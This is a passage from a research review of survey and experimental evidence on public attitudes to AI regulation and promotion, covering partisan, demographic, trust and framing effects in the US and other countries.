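Wording probably explains much of the difference between Annenberg and Navigator. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, and in 2026 that largely meant judging President Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved of his AI policy. Annenberg's other answers fit this explanation, since the parties disagreed mainly about whether the government had done enough. In spring responses that the Annenberg Public Policy Center published in August, 38% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats said the government had done about the right amount, while 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said it had done too much.

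A Republican can be content with the government's record and still want more rules as AI improves. That person would answer "about right" in Annenberg's survey and "more" in Navigator's. Chance may also explain some of the difference between the surveys, because the margin of error on Annenberg's 24-point gap is about 7 points.

But loyalty to the president cannot explain every gap. Pew found Democrats more worried than Republicans about lax regulation in August 2024, when a Democrat was president. The AP-NORC question about speed did not mention the government, yet the parties were 22 points apart. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in late May and early June 2026, the gap was only 5 points, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. Trump has argued against slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have adopted his view between the two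 polls, although differences between the samples could also explain the change. The parties now also differ on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The figures for independents are the least reliable. The spring figure of 72% saying "too little" is based on only 115 people, with a margin of error of about 11 points, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. When Annenberg republished the results, it added people who had not named a party, and the figure for all 162 was 61%. The 61% figure puts independents between the two parties, whereas Navigator's figure puts them slightly below Republicans.

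The majority view on who should regulate AI differs by party. Tech Brew (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted the EU to do so. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports a later Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats were again more sceptical than Republicans. Many Democrats therefore want more regulation from a government they expect to do it badly. In May 2026, Fox News found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

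Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he has. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. Annenberg describes opinion on AI as less polarised than on other issues. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gap on prescription drug costs was only one point larger. The AP-NORC poll is better evidence that neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In that poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

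Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats called promoting technological innovation an extremely or very important aim for the government, which suggests that Republicans don't simply want promotion instead of rules. About half of all adults rated innovation this highly, compared with eight in ten for keeping AI under human control and about as many for protecting workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competition with countries such as China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. These answers don't show how much public money either party would spend on AI.

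### Age and gender

The size of the majority varies modestly with age, and the direction of the difference varies between surveys. In Annenberg's June and July survey, 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 49, 67% of those aged 50 to 64, and 70% of those 65 or over. The share was also lowest among those aged 30 to 49 in the spring survey, at 57%. This adds little confirmation of the pattern, because 93% of the people in the spring survey also answered the later one.

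Questions about speed give conflicting results for the youngest and oldest adults:

- In December 2025, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer a careful approach to developing AI.
- A later poll, in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that voters over 65 were more likely to say the use of AI was moving too fast.
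- In the YouGov poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.
- In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The two Fox results may differ because the December question gave staying ahead of China as the reason to move quickly. Older voters who worry about China could favour speed on that question and still feel uneasy about how fast employers and schools are adopting AI. Young adults' changing views of AI may explain some of the other differences. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The rise since 2025 was the largest of any age group.

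Even so, polls taken at about the same time got opposite results on age. In Annenberg's spring survey, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 32% of those 65 or over. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people through web panels in March, found that 47% of people aged 18 to 34 were optimistic about AI's development, compared with 41% of those 65 or over. The questions were worded differently, but Annenberg's figure deserves more weight because its sample came from a randomly chosen panel.

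The clearest result from outside the US is in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, where support for regulation was 0.60 points higher among people aged 65 or over than among those under 35. The average was far enough above the neutral point that younger people almost certainly supported regulation too, though less strongly. In Annenberg's survey, by contrast, the youngest Americans were among the most supportive of more regulation. Young Americans may be unusual, or their opinions may have changed since the seven-country survey in December 2025.

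Women are more wary of AI than men. In Navigator's October survey, 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% were more hopeful, while men were almost evenly split, with 34% more anxious and 35% more hopeful. The gap was wider among parents. Among mothers, 46% were more anxious and 21% more hopeful, compared with 29% and 37% of fathers. Women also use AI less. In November 2025, 67% of men and 58% of women used it at least occasionally in their personal lives, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

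Men and women differ less on AI policy than in their hopes and fears about the technology. Fox News found in December that women were more likely than men to want careful development, but majorities of both did. In the seven-country survey, gender made no significant difference to support for regulation.

### Education and income

In the seven-country survey, the gaps by education and income were about as large as the gap by age, with more educated and better-off people more supportive of regulation. Like the age gap, these gaps are too small to move a group from agreement to disagreement. However, "elite" respondents in the conjoint experiment had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, so educated people do not consistently favor a stricter approach.

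College education made little difference to Americans' optimism in the Blue Rose survey. Among white voters with a degree, 46% were optimistic about AI and 44% were pessimistic, compared with 41% and 43% of those without one.

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used commercial voter files, which record who took part in elections, to compare voters with non-voters. Voters favoured government regulation of AI more than non-voters and were more sceptical of the technology. Surveys of all adults may therefore slightly understate voters' demand for rules. In the US, turnout is higher among educated and better-off people, so this divide may overlap with differences by education and income.

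### Use of AI

Annenberg's June and July survey offers only limited support for the idea that frequent AI users want governments to leave AI alone. The table shows how people judged the government's record on regulation, in per cent.

| AI use in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 15 | 13 |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 70 | 21 | 8 |
| Many times, or almost every day | 63 | 29 | 6 |

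Heavy users were 8 points less likely than non-users to say "too little", but a clear majority of them still said it. They were more satisfied with the government's record and were the least likely to say that it had done too much. Non-users gave that answer about twice as often. Some of them may object to any government activity, while others may have taken the question to mean that the government had done too much *for* AI. The second possibility would also explain another odd result from the spring, when 12% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect said "too much", compared with 4% of those who expected a very positive one.

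Very optimistic people are one of the few groups in which the majority did not say "too little". Among them, 53% said the government had regulated AI about the right amount and 43% said too little. The group had only 84 members and a margin of error of about 14 points, so its true majority is uncertain. Moderate optimists were evenly divided, with 47% answering "too little" and 46% "about right". In both groups, people who wanted a change mostly wanted more regulation.

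Navigator Research found the same pattern when it asked what people want next. Among frequent AI users, 62% supported more regulation, as did 57% of people who love the technology and 66% of all respondents. Feelings about AI differed far more. Among frequent users, 40% were hopeful and 26% were anxious, while among people who rarely or never use AI, 11% were hopeful and 58% were anxious.

Daily AI users in the Rutgers survey were almost as likely as adults overall to be worried about AI (48% compared with half). They were much more confident that they understood how AI works, but they scored 49% on a test of twelve statements about it, only one point above the average. If heavy users are slightly less eager for regulation, greater knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

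### AI experts

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public but almost as worried about weak regulation. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
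| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56 | 58 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53 | 62 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

The two groups differed by 39 points on AI's effect on the country but by only 2 points on regulation. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* gives the public's answer on regulation as 58% to 21%, but describes it as a judgment of what the government had already done. Pew had asked which outcome worried people more, so these figures are not directly comparable with Annenberg's.

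Experts also differed by workplace and gender. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. The gender gap was wider among experts than among the public, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country.

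Pew did not weight the expert survey, because no reliable figures exist for the make-up of the profession. A sample with more women or more academics could have given a less optimistic picture. The survey also predates the 2024 election and two years of rapid progress in AI, so it shows what experts thought in 2024 rather than what they think now.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Officials can turn their opinions into rules. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and a new sample of 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 75% to 84% among Democrats, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

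Most officials in one party disagreed with most in the other in 2022, but by 2023 majorities in both parties held the same view, though one majority was larger. The gap between the parties fell from 32 to 16 points, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how quickly the parties had changed. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so their answers resemble public opinion more than expert judgment.

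The officials also rated specific federal policies, including some that would support the AI industry. In a regression using a five-point scale, Democrats' ratings were about 0.6 points higher than Republicans' for rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, about 0.5 points higher for subsidies for making computer chips and advanced AI hardware in the US, and about 0.6 points higher for immigration reform for AI developers.

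Democrats supported both safety rules and chip subsidies more than Republicans did, along with retraining, wage subsidies and a stronger social safety net. This result is hard to fit on a single scale from strict to supportive, because the party that wanted safety rules more should then have wanted chip subsidies less. The parties seem to have differed mainly in how much they wanted the government to do, with Republican officials leaning more towards hands-off policy than Democrats.

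The evidence describes parties rather than individuals. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, chosen at random, so about one in ten rated both safety rules and chip subsidies, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. Some Democrats may have wanted the rules and others the subsidies, although a party that leans towards both probably includes many people who want both.

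Officials may also have been thinking of particular laws. President Biden, a Democrat, supported chip subsidies and in August 2022 signed a law providing them. If Democrats had rallied behind that law, their lead in support for subsidies should have grown by 2023, but Hatz and colleagues found no significant change. But Congress was already considering the subsidies during the first survey, so party loyalty could have shaped answers to both surveys.

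These surveys predate the Trump administration's combination of lighter rules and active support for AI. The partisan gap in attitudes to the technology has since reversed. According to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024, compared with 44% and 56% by August 2026. The officials' answers still show that support for rules and support for subsidies can go together, but not which party now favours subsidies more. A Democratic official considering AI subsidies in 2026 would be thinking of money that the Trump administration would hand out.

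## What drives support for rules or for promotion

Age, gender, income and politics only weakly predict how tightly people want governments to control AI. In the American survey analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), these traits explained 6 to 8% of the variation in answers. Researchers have looked for better explanations in how dangerous people think AI is, whether it threatens their job and whom they trust. They have also looked more closely at political outlook.

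Much of the evidence consists of correlations from a single survey. These can show that people who fear AI also want rules, but not that the fear is the reason. A general dislike of new technology could cause both, and only an experiment can rule that out.

### Perceived risk

Bullock and colleagues used the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which 1,099 US adults completed between May and July 2023. Their measure of perceived risk averages four answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements were that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. The researchers compared this measure with support for two kinds of policy:

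- Slowing AI down, which combines three statements about public campaigns and government regulation for that purpose.
- Banning advanced AI, which combines three statements about bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

On seven-point scales, average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans, somewhat above the neutral point of 4. Perceived risk predicted both better than any other variable in the regression. Among people alike on trust and personal traits, those who rated AI's risk 1.6 points higher (one standard deviation) were about 0.8 points more supportive of slowing AI (0.49 standard deviations) and 1 point more supportive of bans (0.59 standard deviations). Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation in support it explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for bans.

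In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, the correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11. It was much stronger in the AIMS survey, at 0.60 for slowing AI and 0.64 for bans, before adjusting for other traits. The surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. A person with high hopes for AI can easily agree that it "requires regulation", but is unlikely to want it slowed down or banned.

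The AIMS questions also overlap, since someone who has just agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction has almost committed themselves to opposing AI smarter than humans. In *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, Mansell, Beyer and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on technological optimism, the belief that technology is good for society. They call it tautological to explain support for AI by positive feelings about technology, because that doesn't explain why some people have those feelings.

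Acquiescence bias may have strengthened the link further. All the statements about risk and bans were worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both. One of the statements about slowing AI was reversed, which allows a rough check. Agreement averaged 4.90 with supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 with opposing it. Without acquiescence, the two averages should add up to 8. They add up to 8.30, so acquiescence added only about 0.15 points to each. It could still inflate the correlation if a minority of respondents agreed with nearly everything.

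*Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) reports a German survey of 1,025 people aged 18 to 74, conducted before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents read a two-page introduction to AI assistants, then rated six ways for the government to make such products more transparent and reduce their energy use. The answers fell into two groups: "soft" measures (information, labels and positive incentives) and "hard" measures (negative incentives, legal standards and bans). On a scale from 1 to 5, soft measures averaged 3.9 for transparency and 3.8 for energy use, compared with 3.5 and 3.6 for hard measures.

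Concern for future generations and their living conditions was the strongest predictor of support for both soft and hard measures, even among people with similar levels of general fear of technology. All the predictors together explained 18 to 25% of the variation in support for soft measures and 12 to 16% for hard ones. The researchers did not ask how dangerous people thought AI was.

The questions about future generations came from a scale of environmental concern, so their link with rules on energy use is no surprise. The link with transparency is more informative because transparency has little to do with the environment. König and colleagues conclude that citizens see AI as a technology with long-term consequences for society. But nearly everyone says they care about future generations (the average was 4.1 out of 5), and people who say so most firmly may also tend to approve of any well-meant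 proposal.

In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo experimentally tested three kinds of argument on large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US between April and August 2024. The arguments were about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation. In most of the countries, all three could change support for rules on subjects from data privacy to the replacement of workers. Perceived risk therefore does seem to affect support for rules, as the correlations suggest.

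On most subjects, however, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support more than any other argument changed it. Neither the AIMS survey nor the German one measured how costly people thought regulation would be. Their models may therefore overestimate how much fear of AI increases support for regulation, if the people who fear AI most also expect regulation to cost little.

### Self-interest at work

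Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation in the seven-country survey, even though workers have often campaigned for rules that protect their jobs. Perhaps people do not know how exposed their jobs are to AI, in which case telling them should change their answers.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology will affect either routine or white-collar work, while a comparison group read about something else. The researchers expected news about job losses to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work described. On average the news had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and as expected. They may find it easier to picture a machine doing their own tasks.

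Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Piero Stanig and a colleague surveyed about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the US, according to the European University Institute. The workers came from 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI. A randomly chosen group watched a video of ChatGPT performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. On average, watching the video made people more optimistic about the technology, although a substantial share felt more threatened.

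Workers who felt threatened became more supportive of regulation and redistribution and more favourable to "backlash" political parties, while those who became optimistic moved the other way. Self-interest could therefore strongly affect individuals' views without changing the average for their occupation. The reactions may not have caused these shifts, however, because the researchers could randomise who saw the video but not how people reacted to it. Workers who felt threatened may already have differed from the others, for example in job security.

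Exposure to AI can help workers as well as harm them. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and more inclined towards the mainstream right. These people may expect to gain from the technology. For example, a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with AI is highly exposed to it but has no obvious reason to want it restricted.

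Workers who feel threatened by automation may want money more than rules. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. The information changed the levels of taxation and government payments the workers wanted. A laid-off translator might gain more from unemployment benefits than from a safety audit of the software that replaced them, so fear of job loss does not necessarily lead people to support strict AI rules.

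People's policy views can change without any change in how secure they feel. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that direct exposure to generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and made them more positive about the technology. Even so, they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Self-interest cannot easily explain this result, but people may have felt safe themselves and worried about others.

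### Economic and moral reasons together

A person may want to restrict AI because it eliminates jobs, because it is unfair, or both. These reasons are hard to separate in an ordinary survey, since the same system can do both kinds of harm. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) separated them with a 2019 conjoint experiment on 932 people in Germany, the UK, China, Chile and India. Each respondent saw five pairs of invented algorithms with randomly varied features and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit.

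The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that respondents chose to prohibit an algorithm, compared with an algorithm without that feature. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. For results marked "weak", chance alone would produce an effect at least this large 5 to 10 times in 100.

| Country | High risk to the respondent's job | Creates new jobs | Takes data without consent | Discriminates |
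|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| UK | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 (weak) | +4 (n.s.) |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | about 0 (n.s.) | +9 |
| India | +7 | −7 (weak) | +8 | +2 (n.s.) |

Economic effects mattered in every country, while the importance of moral faults varied. Ehret concludes that the harm from ethically and socially questionable systems "vastly outweighs" their net economic benefits, but this conclusion depends on his weighing four moral faults together against two economic features. His worst system took private data, discriminated, made choices between humans and money, and was impossible to understand.

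In a more even comparison, of two moral features with two economic ones, moral objections clearly outweigh economic effects only in Germany. There, taking data without consent and discriminating together add 39 points to the chance of prohibition, while the gap between an algorithm that only threatens jobs and one that only creates them is 28 points. In the UK the two totals are almost equal, at 24 and 25 points. In China, Chile and India the economic features have the larger effect, by 4 to 11 points.

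The economic results offer little support for a narrow theory of self-interest. The prospect of new jobs for society as a whole had about as large an effect as the risk of unemployment for respondents and people like them, and a larger one in China. The economic results also did not differ by the skill level of respondents' occupations. People seem to have been thinking about employment in general as much as about their own jobs.

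The study averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, so the differences between countries are uncertain. The Indian sample was only 30% female and mostly urban and educated. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so the results do not show how many people want bans.

### Trust in those who would regulate

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI reports a spring 2025 Ipsos survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of 30 countries. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were slightly higher. The average was 54%, and trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%).

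Survey results give no sign that people must trust their government to want AI regulation. The Ipsos results cover six of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. Among those six, trust in government was highest in India (65%) and lowest in the US (31%) and the UK (39%), yet Indians agreed least that AI requires regulation, while Britons and Americans agreed most. Six countries are too few to establish a general pattern.

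Results for individuals are mixed. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted governments more were *less* supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. This is because they usually also trusted AI companies and the technology itself, and therefore saw less need to slow AI down. In a regression that controls for trust in companies and AI, people who trusted governments more tended to be slightly more supportive of slowing AI, with an effect of 0.08 standard deviations.

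Bullock and colleagues emphasise a larger effect, 0.16 on support for slowing AI and 0.12 on support for bans, based on a broader index of government trust. Two-thirds of that index consists of questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People can believe governments have that power without trusting them, so the smaller effect is the better estimate for trust itself.

In Germany, trust in the government and parliament made no difference to support for either soft or hard measures. People who thought the political parties were competent to regulate AI were more supportive of soft measures, but not of hard ones. In the seven-country experiment, trust in government was more strongly related to people's views on who should write the rules than to their views on whether there should be any.

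Trust in companies works differently. AIMS respondents who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI (by 0.14 standard deviations), but no less supportive of bans once the model included perceived risk. König and colleagues found that Germans who trusted technology companies were more supportive of soft measures, which rely on companies to cooperate, but no less supportive of hard ones. A company scandal in Germany might therefore weaken support for voluntary labels without creating much new support for bans.

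### How people can want rules from a government they distrust

People can distrust a government's intentions and still believe in its power. In the AIMS survey, Americans rated their trust in governments at an average of 3.1 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the 3.4 they gave companies. But when asked whether governments have the power to enforce AI rules effectively, they averaged 4.8. A person may doubt that officials are honest and still think only government can stop a company from releasing a dangerous product.

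Binding rules also limit what officials can do. If a law requires every AI system in a hospital to pass an independent audit, a minister cannot quietly exempt a company that donated to their party, and a patient can take a hospital that skips the audit to court. Someone who distrusts politicians has good reason to prefer such a law to private agreements between ministers and companies. Distrust may therefore affect the form of the rules people want, which would fit the finding that Americans most trust independent experts to regulate AI.

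Wanting rules can cause distrust, too. An American who wants strict AI regulation and sees the federal government trying to remove it would reasonably say they do not trust the government to regulate AI responsibly. In that case, the low figure of 31% partly reflects demand for regulation.

Answers about trust also depend on the wording and on feelings that have nothing to do with AI. In spring 2025, Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country and three major powers to regulate AI "effectively". Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country. The table gives the median share across the countries surveyed.

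| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively (%) | Do not trust it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53 | 34 |
| US | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

The EU's lead probably reflects general opinions of the EU more than judgments of its AI Act. Majorities in Nigeria and Canada trusted the EU to regulate AI, though few people in either country are likely to know the law well. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the US to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left.

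People who were excited about AI also generally trusted regulators more. Among Greeks, 62% of those mainly excited trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. Much as in the AIMS survey, the people most worried about AI want more restraint but are the least confident that anyone will impose it well.

### Political outlook

The evidence conflicts on whether people on the left want more regulation of AI than people on the right, as they do on many economic questions. In most American polls, Democrats support AI regulation more than Republicans do, by 5 to 24 points. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant effect of left–right ideology on support for regulation across the seven countries they studied. The British research organisation NatCen also found support equally high on the left and the right, and suggests that digital skills and income may matter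 more.

Even in the US, party can matter less than education or age. According to Stanford HAI, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in the 2025 CHIP50 survey said that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough. The gap was 12 points between college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and 15 points between people aged 65 or over and those aged 30 to 49.

The difference between ideology and party may explain part of the conflict. Ideology describes a person's general views, while party supporters also take cues from their leaders. Party loyalty affects answers about the government's record but has little effect on answers about whether AI requires regulation.

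"Left" and "right" also combine attitudes that may have opposite effects on support for AI regulation. In Germany, people who want less state intervention in the economy were less supportive of hard measures. In the AIMS survey, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans on advanced AI, by 0.11 standard deviations. A voter on the right may dislike both rules for business and the idea of machines that are smarter than people or can feel. If these attitudes roughly cancel out, researchers who use a single left–right scale will find no effect even though political values matter.

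Statistical adjustment can also hide political differences. In AIMS, the link between conservatism and support for bans shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for perceived risk. Conservatives apparently wanted bans because they saw more danger. In Germany, the effect of market-liberal views weakened when the model included environmental concern. Left and right differ partly in how much they care about the environment, so controlling for that concern removes some of the political difference. Adjustment cannot fully explain the seven-country result, because ideology also made little difference when Lundgren and Tallberg simply split their sample by it.

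Most of the evidence that politics has only a weak effect on these attitudes dates from before 2026, and American opinion may be starting to divide. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that through 2025 the parties did not clearly differ in how likely people thought AI was to take their jobs. By early 2026, a small gap of 4.2 points had appeared. If the gap grows, and if perceived risk affects support for rules, the parties could also divide over AI policy.

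### Attitudes to promotion

Nearly all these researchers asked about restraining AI, so their findings explain much less about why people want governments to promote it. The German survey is a partial exception because it included questions about positive incentives for companies. Answers about incentives and bans formed two separate scales, so support for one was not simply opposition to the other. People who cared more about future generations supported both soft measures, such as incentives, and hard measures, such as bans, so the same motive can lead a person to want both rewards and rules. But the incentives were for making AI more transparent or energy-efficient, not for developing it faster.

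Optimism is a more likely motive for wanting faster development. Across countries, excitement about AI is closely correlated with support for public investment in the electricity and internet capacity AI needs. The evidence about individuals is less direct. In the experiment with the ChatGPT videos, workers who became more optimistic reduced their support for regulation, but this could mean they had become more favorable to either subsidies or a hands-off policy.

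PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which people who were optimistic about AI still wanted the government to act. They tended to favour funding for higher education, job retraining and financial help for workers moving to new industries, while more pessimistic people preferred heavy regulation or bans. These programmes help people adapt to AI and may make its spread easier to accept, but most of the money goes to workers and colleges. People who support retraining may see no reason to give tax credits to companies whose software replaces workers.

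## What information and arguments change

If optimism about AI makes people want the state to promote it, good news about AI should raise their support for subsidies. Most framing experiments measure only attitudes toward restraining AI, but two recent ones also measured attitudes toward state support for it.

### Good and bad news about the environment

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A control group of 426 read nothing. About 860 people read the good news that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. About 860 others read the bad news that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity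 as Ireland uses in a year, and that AI worldwide could eventually need as much as Sweden.

Everyone then rated two statements from −100 to 100: that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, and that the government should financially support AI-enabled heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The table gives the control group's average ratings. For the other two groups, it gives those averages plus the estimated effect of the news.

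| Policy | No news | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | 37.4 | 47.1 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | 22.1 | 0.4 |

Good news raised support for the subsidies by 15.4 points. Bad news lowered it by 6.3 points and raised support for rules by 5.4. Support for rules was 4.2 points lower after good news, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

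The largest of these shifts covers about 8% of the 200-point scale, and the other three cover 2 to 3% each. On a seven-point scale, the largest would be about half a point and the others less than a fifth of a point. No group's average crossed the neutral point of 0. After good news, the average respondent favoured both policies but still supported rules more than subsidies. After bad news, the average respondent was neutral about subsidies.

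The 15.4 points probably overstate how much good news about AI raises support for subsidies in general. The good-news text described energy savings in buildings, which gave people a direct reason to support subsidies for a technology that saves energy in buildings. The bad-news text was about chatbots and search engines, not heating. Brodeur and his co-authors acknowledge this mismatch. Because of it, the experiment cannot show whether good news is more persuasive than bad, or whether opinions on subsidies are easier to change than opinions on rules. For a fair comparison, the researchers could also have asked about subsidies for data centres.

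Bad news about AI's effect on the environment changed people's beliefs far more than their policy views. Ratings of that effect fell by 29.4 points, more than five times the rise in support for environmental rules. The news was relevant to those rules, which could limit the electricity that AI companies use. Support may have risen less because many people already wanted such rules or had other reasons for their views.

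The smaller effects also depend on how the data are analyzed. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach the 5% significance threshold. In a two-sided test, the rise in support for rules after bad news narrowly misses that threshold (p = 0.053). Without adjustments for traits such as age and trust in scientists, the fall in support for subsidies after bad news shrinks to 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. The effect of good news on subsidies is slightly larger without them, at 17.3 points.

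Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made little difference. Information about one kind of AI affected opinions of other kinds. Bad news about AI and electricity lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, and good news about AI and buildings made people about 8 points more inclined to pay for a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a campaign about AI in medicine could also change opinions about AI in banking.

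### A politician's promise or warning

Jobs are a more familiar subject of political argument than the electricity use of AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read nothing, while the others read one of three short statements by an invented politician:

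- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised policies to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both kinds of policy.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two arguments for their view. Next they picked any number of policies they liked from a list of nine. The table shows the change in the share giving each answer after reading each statement, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

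| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Makes a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | n.s. |
| Wants tax credits and subsidies for innovation | +3.3 | +3.6 | n.s. |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The statements would move that figure to between about 61% and 71%, so a clear majority wanted intervention whatever the politician had said. But "intervene" is vague, and someone who wants the state to pay for AI research could answer yes, as could someone who wants a ban. The arguments people gave suggest that most were thinking of protection, since they mainly mentioned job losses, the need for regulation or a general dislike of AI.

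The tax-credit result is the closest this experiment came to measuring support for promoting AI. The policy offered help to any firm willing to invest in innovation and did not mention AI, so some supporters may have had other industries in mind. Reading any statement also seems to have made people pick more policies. Among respondents who passed an attention check, even the optimistic statement raised support for constraints on big technology companies, by 2.4 points. But this tendency does not explain the tax-credit result, because the pessimistic statement raised support for several other policies and left support for tax credits almost unchanged.

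The effects differed between countries. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 5.7 points in the US but had no clear effect in Germany or Italy. The pessimistic statement increased it by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the US, while the 2.7-point increase in Germany could be due to chance. The overall 2.6-point fall after the optimistic statement is the least certain of the three main effects, since a simpler test without adjustments gives a p-value of 0.095.

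The groups were not perfectly comparable either. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and those who gave up were more often young, poor or less educated. Reweighting the sample to correct for this made the effects slightly larger. The 9.3-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups is the most reliable figure, because both groups had to answer the same kind of questions.

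### Whether opposing messages cancel out

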